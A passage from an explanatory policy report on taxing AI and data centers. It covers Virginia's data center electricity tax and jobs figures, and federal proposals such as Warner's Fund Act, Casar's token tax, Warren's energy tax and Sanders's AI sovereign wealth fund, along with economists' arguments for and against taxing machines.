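Counties benefit much more directly than the state does. Data centers provide up to 31 percent of local tax revenue in some parts of Virginia, according to a JLARC report cited by WYDaily. Most of this revenue comes from taxes on buildings and the equipment inside them. It can pay for schools or keep residents' property taxes lower.

But local taxes on data centers would not help a struggling town that has no data centers. JLARC found that economically distressed areas could have trouble attracting them, partly because companies prefer sites that are ready to build on.

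Permanent jobs are a much smaller benefit. JLARC's 2024 study credited the industry with 74,000 jobs in Virginia, but 80 percent of them came from construction, according to *Primary documents*, an online summary of the study. Only about 4,400 people worked directly for data centers, and a typical site had around 50 workers. The study used data from 2021 to 2023, so the numbers are probably higher now. Companies that use the exemption reported 9,395 jobs in the year to June 2025, including 1,610 new ones, according to the Department of Taxation. They invested $48.6 billion that year, or about $30 million for each new job.

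Georgia's audit found a similar pattern. It attributed 8,505 construction-related jobs to the state's exemption but only 1,641 jobs related to running the centers.

The industry's supporters can point out that the exemption compares well with other incentives when construction and supplier jobs are counted. *Data center sales tax break cost state $4 billion over 5 years* (Scott, 2026) cites a finding from JLARC's November report of 29 jobs for every $1 million of sales tax that companies avoided, or about $34,500 per job. Cardinal News noted that an earlier JLARC analysis had found the exemption more than four times as effective at creating jobs as other tax exemptions. The result depends on how much of the investment the exemption attracted, and many of the jobs end when construction does.

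In October, a Senate investigation co-authored by Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts accused major technology companies of misleading the public about the costs and benefits of data centers (Popli, 2026, *Senate Investigation Challenges Big Tech’s Case for AI Data Centers*). The Virginia figures support that criticism when a company presents construction jobs as permanent, but they also show that data centers bring communities large tax revenue.

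### What host communities bear

According to a JLARC presentation, even a small data center of 18 megawatts needs about as much power as a mid-sized car factory. It employs far fewer people, and its neighbors live with the noise and new power lines. The budget compromise's rules for data centers may matter more to those neighbors than the tax. The compromise created a framework for enforceable noise standards and rules on water cooling systems, according to The Commonwealth Institute, a Virginia think tank.

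Virginia's State Corporation Commission has separately ordered data centers and other large electricity customers to pay for certain new transmission projects built for them. Utilities could previously spread those costs over households and small businesses, according to FOX 5 DC's *Virginia orders data centers to pay for new transmission infrastructure*. The Data Center Coalition responded that the industry is committed to paying the full cost of the energy it uses, according to E&E News' *Virginia to offload more grid costs onto data centers*. The order addresses residents' complaints about power bills more directly than a tax whose revenue goes to the state.

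### Lessons for a federal tax

Virginia's experience supports Warner's claim that data centers are an "easy" place to collect a tax, but mainly if the tax is on electricity. Utilities already measure each customer's power use, and the state doesn't need to know how much of a building runs AI, information that Warner's Fund Act would require. Taxing self-generated power takes more work, because operators have to report it and two state agencies have to check it.

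The tax also reaches existing data centers immediately, whereas Warner's would affect them only when they bought equipment. But at its current rate, it would raise less than his plan. Matching the Fund's estimated $5.9 billion a year would require taxing about 536 billion kilowatt-hours, nearly ten times the amount at which Virginia reaches its limit. Virginia has about one-seventh of the country's data centers, according to Warner's office, so a federal version would probably need a higher rate.

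Electricity use is a poor measure of the burden data centers place on other people. Donnellan notes that Virginia charges the same rate at night as during peak demand, and the same rate for renewable power as for fossil fuel power. Electricity use also doesn't show how many workers AI has replaced. If more efficient chips let a data center do twice as much work with the same power, its tax would stay the same. The tax does reward efficiency, since a data center that cuts its power use by one megawatt all year saves about $96,000 in tax before any refund.

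Customers will pay some of the cost. In a shared data center, the landlord may pay the electricity bill and charge tenants for the tax, depending on their contracts. A tenant using a tenth of the power in the 100-megawatt center could owe about $870,000 a year, even if it did nothing with AI. Any refund would go to the landlord, and the tenant might need a clause in its lease to get a share.

### Will companies build in other states?

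Tax incentives are a key factor in where large operators build, according to Uptime Institute's *UII Update 487* (2026). Virginia's exemption became a model for other states, as DC Byte's *What New Taxes Mean for Virginia’s Data Center Market* (2026) explains, and about 38 to 40 states now have one. Texas's exemption costs the state more than $1 billion a year, and Cobler and Mahajan (2026) reported in *Texas losing a billion dollars a year on data center tax break* that it would soon be the most expensive in the country.

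The threat to leave has become less convincing, however, because other states are also reconsidering their support for data centers. At least 14 considered ending or limiting data center development this year, and Texas's governor proposed ending that state's exemption, according to The Commonwealth Institute. *Data Centers To Lose Out on Tax Breaks* (Robinson, 2026) reports that Washington State has ended its exemption for replacement servers and that its governor now wants to end the remaining one. E&E News' *Virginia Dems clinch deal to tax data centers* attributes the Virginia senators' confidence partly to these changes in other states. A federal tax would remove the advantage of moving to another state, although companies could still build abroad.

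There is no clear sign so far that Virginia's tax has driven investment away. Amazon bought land in Northern Virginia for a data center in March, while the Senate was trying to end the exemption, but that was before lawmakers agreed on the electricity tax. A few months of collections can't show much about projects that take years to plan. Companies may also respond less because the tax is temporary, and a data center they start planning now might not open until after the tax expires.

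Companies choosing a site may worry more about further changes, because losing the tax exemption would cost them far more than the electricity tax does. A committee of state lawmakers has until December 15 to recommend ways to get revenue directly from the industry, according to The Daily Signal's *Data Center Tax Break Under Fire*, and senators have promised to keep trying to end the exemption. Luke Torian, who chairs the House Appropriations Committee, opposes ending it early because he thinks that would damage Virginia's reputation with businesses, according to WTVR (2026).

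## Other answers to the question of who should pay

Since March, other politicians have proposed taxing most of the businesses that Warner left out, including AI developers and employers that replace staff with AI. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists ten taxes on data centers and another ten on AI companies and their products.

The taxes most closely linked to job losses tend to be the hardest to collect. Economists often recommend taxing consumers' purchases or unusually high profits instead, but those taxes don't depend on whether a company has replaced any workers.

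### A tax on tokens

AI models break text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In an op-ed published by his office, Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, argues that developers already keep the records a tax would need because they often charge business customers by the token.

Casar's AI Tax and Work Protection Act would charge large AI companies the greater of 2 percent of the value of their tokens or 3 percent of their revenue from AI services, according to *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026). In an interview excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *The AI Token Tax*, Casar said he included both measures so that companies couldn't lower their tax by redefining a token.

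A company with $10 billion in AI sales would owe $300 million on its revenue. It would owe more under the token measure only if its tokens were worth over $15 billion, which could happen if it gave many away or used many itself.

Open-weight models are harder to tax because companies can download and run them without buying tokens. Under Rep. Greg Casar's bill, a company running one would owe the tax if it used the model to reduce its workforce costs, according to *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026). A bank, for example, could avoid the tax by claiming it used the model to improve service, and the government would have to prove otherwise.

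The rates would rise if unemployment went above 5 percent. PRIA's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a summary of the bill, specifies U-4, which counts the unemployed and people who have given up looking because they think there is no work for them. U-4 would rise in an ordinary recession, when AI companies might already be losing customers, but not if graduates took warehouse jobs instead of office jobs, which may be the main harm to young people so far.

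All the money would go to a new Work Protection Administration, which would give grants to governments, colleges and nonprofits to hire people for work such as child care and building housing. No more than 20 percent could go to training. Casar said that answering mass unemployment with training alone would be like "offering swimming lessons on the Titanic."

If the tax raised about $5.9 billion a year, as much as Warner's Fund might receive, it would pay for about 98,000 jobs at $60,000 each in pay and benefits. The program would need much higher tax rates to replace most of the jobs lost in a wave of mass layoffs.

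Two large unions, the American Federation of Teachers and the American Federation of State, County and Municipal Employees, support the bill. So does Serena Booth, a computer scientist at Brown University, who argues that the tax will raise little money if predictions of mass job losses are wrong. That is only partly true, because the rates would stay low but revenue would still grow with AI sales, even if most customers used AI without cutting staff.

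Douglas Holtz-Eakin, who runs the center-right think tank American Action Forum, asks how a government could identify a single token, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026). This would be a serious problem for a tax of a fixed amount per token, but it matters less for Casar's bill, which taxes the tokens' value. If a developer put twice as much text into each token, it would sell half as many but could charge about twice as much for each.

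### Elizabeth Warren's energy tax

In May, Warren proposed a federal excise tax on the energy that data centers use. She wants to focus it on companies that can afford it and to charge larger data centers more, according to *Why We Need to Tax AI* (Warren, 2026). She didn't propose a rate.

Sen. Kelly's office says in *AI for America* that data centers use about 4 percent of the nation's electricity. Americans use roughly 4 trillion kilowatt-hours a year, so raising $5.9 billion would take a tax of about 3.7 cents per kilowatt-hour, more than three times Virginia's rate. Data centers are using more electricity every year, so a lower rate could eventually raise the same amount.

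As in Virginia, companies could reduce the tax they owe by using more efficient chips. They could also run their models abroad, or generate their own power if Congress didn't tax it.

Warren presents the energy tax as one part of a much larger plan. She also wants higher taxes on corporations and capital gains, a stronger minimum tax on the largest corporations, and a wealth tax. The wealth tax would reach AI founders whose fortunes are in unsold shares, because the income tax doesn't cover gains on shares until they are sold.

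She would spend the money on universal health care, free education, apprenticeships, a job guarantee and better unemployment insurance. Universal health care would especially help people who lose their insurance along with their jobs, and they wouldn't have to prove that AI took their jobs. But an energy tax that raised a few billion dollars a year could pay for only a tiny part of these programs, so the plan depends on her other taxes.

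### Contributions from AI companies

Senator Mark Kelly's AI Horizon Fund would collect money from the largest AI companies. His roadmap suggests charging them for their use of power, water and land, or taking a share of their AI windfalls or of their profits from AI advertising tools. It does not choose among these options, which would affect different companies. A charge on power would fall on the companies with the most computing capacity, while a charge on advertising profits would collect little from a developer that sells subscriptions.

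Kelly's plan would pay for union apprenticeships, community college courses and more generous unemployment insurance, as well as energy and water projects. Kelly wants the spending to be mandatory, so it would not need Congress's approval every year, as spending under Warner's bill would. This would make the money more reliable, but some of it would go to infrastructure instead of workers.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic has suggested a simpler option, a 3 percent tax on the revenue AI companies earn when people use their models, with the government redistributing the proceeds. Osmonbekov reports that Amodei admitted this was against his financial interest. The tax could cost Anthropic more than some rivals, because a company that adds AI to a search engine and earns its money from advertisements might report little revenue from the model. Casar's token measure would partly solve this problem.

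In a January essay, Amodei also warned billionaires that if they didn't support a good tax, they would get a bad one "designed by a mob," according to Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026). Warner has given a similar warning about pitchforks. Gabriel Weinberg, founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, said the company would be willing to pay a 10 percent tax on the tokens it uses.

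### Charging employers that replace workers

Sen. Bernie Sanders proposed a "robot tax" in October 2025. *The Big Tech Oligarchs War Against Workers* (2025), from his office, describes it as an excise tax on AI and automation technology, with the money going to the workers affected. It doesn't give a rate or define "robot." Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, called the idea "dead on arrival," according to the Washington Examiner's *Sanders plans ‘robot tax’ legislation to save jobs from AI*.

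Defining a robot would be difficult even in a factory, where a packing line could count as one machine or 50. It would be harder in an office, where the "robot" might be a feature in accounting software the company already owned. Companies would have a strong incentive to describe their software as a tool for staff instead of a replacement for them.

Congress could instead charge employers for layoffs, whatever the cause. States already do something similar, since a company generally pays a higher unemployment tax when more of its former workers claim benefits. But a layoff charge would miss employers that stop hiring beginners, which is the clearest change in the payroll records. It would also miss a new company that used AI from the start and took customers from an older one with hundreds of clerks. And it would give companies another reason not to hire, since every new employee could later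 cost them a layoff charge.

Sanders's report also proposes that companies give substantial severance, in shares, to anyone they lay off because of AI. This would link the payer to the worker more directly than any of the taxes would, but it would work only if companies admitted that AI was the reason or someone proved it.

His broadest idea is to end accelerated deductions for equipment across the economy, not only in AI data centers. The report estimates that this would raise about $1.5 trillion over ten years, which could pay for much larger worker programs than Warner's. Most of the companies affected would be outside the AI industry.

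### Public stakes in AI companies

Sanders's Senate bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, would take shares instead of cash. A company with more than $200 million in yearly receipts from AI or advanced robotics would have to issue enough new shares to give the government a 50% stake. A company with 1 billion shares would issue another billion, halving each existing owner's stake.

A company with other businesses would first have to split off its AI business, and the tax would apply only to the new company. The American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition* points out that the bill covers data centers, AI chips and robots as well as large models, so it would affect many companies besides the best-known developers.

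Sen. Bernie Sanders' office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the shares would be worth $7 trillion. A 5 percent annual payout would be $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 per person. The money would go to everyone or to needs such as health care and housing, with nothing reserved for people who lose their jobs.

It isn't clear where the cash for these payments would come from. Under the bill, the fund couldn't be forced to sell shares to make them, so it would depend mainly on dividends. To send the fund $350 billion, the companies would have to pay about $700 billion in dividends, because private owners would get the other half. The largest cloud and AI companies are spending roughly $700 billion on data centers in 2026.

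Sanders's office also claims that the companies, not the government, would bear the losses if share prices fell. The government would not have paid for the shares, but the fund would still lose value and might have to cut its payments.

The bill could also make it much harder for companies to raise money. Whenever a company sold new shares, it would have to give the fund the same number for free. If it sold $1 billion of shares to build a data center, private investors would provide all the money, but private owners would get only half the value. The data center would have to be worth more than $2 billion for those owners to gain. Companies could largely avoid this problem by borrowing or spending their profits, since the fund would then share the cost as well as the gain. Start-ups often have no profits and few lenders, so they would have the most trouble.

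Public ownership could protect jobs in a way that a tax can't. A seven-member commission would vote the government's shares and choose board members, with workers' welfare as one of its goals. It could, for example, press a company not to market a product as a replacement for staff. The American Action Forum objects that having the government in the boardroom would create bad incentives. Officials who wanted larger payments for voters might be lenient with companies that were half publicly owned.

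Some AI companies support a milder version. The bill quotes OpenAI's proposal for a "Public Wealth Fund" that would give every citizen a stake in growth from AI, and Anthropic's proposal for a sovereign wealth fund to share the industry's wealth more equally. Sam Altman met with Sanders in June and agreed that the public should have a stake, but he might not accept giving up half of OpenAI.

President Trump has also proposed that the government own part of AI companies, according to Fortune (2026), but the White House hadn't said how much it would own or what it would do with the shares. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wants to use them for Trump Accounts, the government's savings accounts for children. The LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left*, by the legal scholars whose idea Sanders adopted, warns that the alternative to his bill could be "corrupt backroom deals." A law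 that applied the same terms to every company would reduce that risk.

### The case against taxing inputs

Economists generally advise governments not to tax the things businesses use to make other things. Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees set out the theory in 1971. Suppose an insurer can process a claim for $10 with AI or $10.50 with staff. A 10 percent tax on AI would raise the cost of processing a claim with AI to $11, so the insurer would use staff. Each claim would then use 50 cents more of the country's resources, and the tax would raise no money. A tax on insurance policies would raise money without changing how the insurer processed claims.

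The advice assumes that the government can use other taxes to help people who lose from a new technology. In practice, an income tax treats a clerk the same as a plumber with equal pay, even if AI threatens only the clerk. A tax on the machines that replace clerks could support clerks' wages when the income tax can't.

In the model in *Should Robots Be Taxed?*, by Joao Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles, the government should tax robots while people who trained for routine jobs are still working and can't easily change occupations. Once they retire, the best tax is zero, because younger people will have chosen other careers. This supports a temporary tax like Warner's, although a generation of workers takes decades to retire, not five years. The argument is also less reassuring for AI, because young people are the ones losing ground and may not know which careers are safe.

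In *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, Arnaud Costinot and Iván Werning estimated that a tax on industrial robots should be 1 to 3.7 percent of a robot's value, based on how robots affect workers at different pay levels. Losing bonus depreciation would cost an AI data center's owner about 2.6 percent of the price of its equipment, so Warner's change is within that range.

That doesn't prove he chose the right amount, because AI may affect different people than factory robots do. If AI mainly reduced the pay of well-paid programmers and lawyers, there would be less reason to tax it to reduce inequality. Costinot and Werning also found that the best tax could fall as automation spread, even if inequality kept growing.

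### Do U.S. taxes already favor machines?

The case against taxing machines is weaker if the tax system already favors them. In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020), Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated that taxes took about 25 to 33 percent of the return from labor but only about 5 percent of the return from equipment and software after the 2017 tax cuts. They concluded that this difference led companies to automate too much.

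An employer that pays a worker $60,000 also owes about $4,600 in payroll taxes. If software could do the job for $62,000, the employer would save money by switching, even though the software would cost more than the worker's pay. Either a cut in payroll taxes or a tax that raised the software's cost could prevent this.

Warren and Sanders both use this argument. It is a good reason to tax equipment and labor more equally, but the tax gap may be smaller than it looks because payroll taxes help workers earn Social Security and Medicare benefits.

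Warner's change would narrow the gap only slightly. Most employers rent AI instead of buying servers, and they can deduct the subscription immediately, just as they deduct wages. They would notice the change only if AI companies raised prices. If servers made up half the cost of an AI service, a 3 percent increase in server costs would raise its price by about 1.5 percent. The payroll tax on a worker would stay the same.

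### Taxing consumers instead

*The future of tax policy* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) proposes relying more on taxes on consumption, including AI services that people buy for themselves. Korinek and Lockwood note that about three-quarters of federal tax revenue comes from labor, so AI could reduce revenue just as more people needed help. They oppose taxing computing equipment, which they compare to taxing steel during the industrial revolution. Korinek has an unpaid position on Anthropic's economic advisory council, but the company had no role in the article.

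In their version of a token tax, consumers would pay and businesses would be exempt. This would avoid taxing business inputs, but it would fit badly with the idea that companies should pay for the jobs they cut. A student who used a chatbot for homework would pay the tax, while a bank that used the same model to replace its clerks would not, though the government could still spend the revenue on helping those clerks.

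Korinek and Lockwood also support taxing economic rents, which are profits beyond what a company needs to justify an investment. A company with the only copy of a valuable dataset might earn such profits, and taxing them wouldn't stop it from using the data. Korinek and Lockwood think a corporate income tax could target these profits if companies could deduct enough depreciation and interest to leave normal profits untaxed. Their argument is close to the Tax Foundation's case for immediate deductions, but it doesn't justify a tax system that subsidizes borrowing.

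Their advice would change if AI systems eventually ran companies and reinvested nearly everything they earned. Little of the money would then go to wages or consumer purchases, so the government would need to tax the resources the AI systems accumulated. They think public funds that own shares in AI companies deserve attention now, because the funds would grow if AI transformed the economy and cost little if it didn't.

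### Who would end up paying

In *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, Albrecht distinguishes taxes on computing equipment from taxes on its use. Warner's change would tax new equipment, while electricity and token taxes apply to use. The company that pays either kind of tax may be able to pass on the cost.

If Congress taxed electricity tomorrow, data center owners with long fixed-price contracts would bear much of the cost at first, because they couldn't move their buildings or raise their prices. Over time they would build fewer data centers, so computing would become more expensive and customers would bear more of the tax. Chipmakers might also have to cut their prices to keep selling as many chips. Owners would bear less of Warner's tax at first, since it would apply only to equipment they could still decide not to install.

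More expensive computing would help workers who compete with AI but hurt electricians who build data centers and employees who use AI to get more done. Gordon and Patel note that businesses could pass on a token tax by raising the prices of many other goods and services. Households, including those of displaced workers, would then pay part of the tax.

A tax of a few percent would probably save few jobs. If AI could do a $60,000 job for $10,000 a year, a 3 percent tax would add $300, and the employer would still save $49,700. A tax high enough to keep the employer from replacing the worker would also slow useful AI. Gordon and Patel point out that a tax that sharply reduced AI use would also shrink its own revenue. For Warner, who wants to fund worker programs without slowing AI, a small effect on employers' decisions is an advantage.

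ITIF's *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* (2026) argues that AI will lower prices, which will increase spending and create jobs. The think tank wants more worker training and better unemployment insurance, so it shares some of Warner's goals, but it opposes funding them with a tax on computing. Even if AI does create jobs across the country, a 50-year-old bookkeeper who loses work to it may not get one of them.

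### Was Warner right to choose data centers?

Taxing data centers, as Warner proposes, makes the tax easier to collect, but it is a poor way to charge the companies that cut jobs. The table compares his bill with three alternatives in five situations.

| Situation | Fund Act | Electricity tax | Casar's token tax | Charge on layoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An insurer replaces 200 clerks with AI from a U.S. data center | Only when the center installs equipment | Yes | Yes | Yes |
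| The same insurer uses a data center in Canada | No | No | Probably, if a U.S. company sells the AI | Yes |
| A bank uses AI in the U.S. and stops hiring graduates | Only when the center installs equipment | Yes | Yes | No |
| A drug company uses AI for research and cuts no jobs | Only when the center installs equipment | Yes | Yes, unless it qualifies for a research exemption | No |
| A hospital stores records in a center that runs no AI | No | Yes | No | No |

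The Fund Act handles the last case better than an electricity tax, because its 20 percent test leaves out data centers that do little or no AI work. But neither tax would treat the insurer differently from the drug company, since both companies may use the same servers. Casar's token tax wouldn't treat them differently either. Only a charge on employers would, but it would miss the bank.

Moving computing abroad would undermine a tax on data centers more than a tax on AI sales. An insurer in Ohio can get its AI from Canada as easily as from Virginia, and its clerks would lose their jobs either way. Mike Rounds, the Republican who joined Warner in proposing an AI commission, told Roll Call that taxing AI would slow it down or send it elsewhere.

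Congress could reduce this problem by taxing AI services based on the customer's location, as states do with many sales taxes. The insurer's AI supplier would then owe the same tax whether its servers were in Virginia or Canada. The IRS would need foreign suppliers to register and report their American sales, which would be harder than locating data centers in the United States. Large suppliers would probably comply to keep their American customers, but an insurer could still avoid the tax by running an open-weight model on its own computers.
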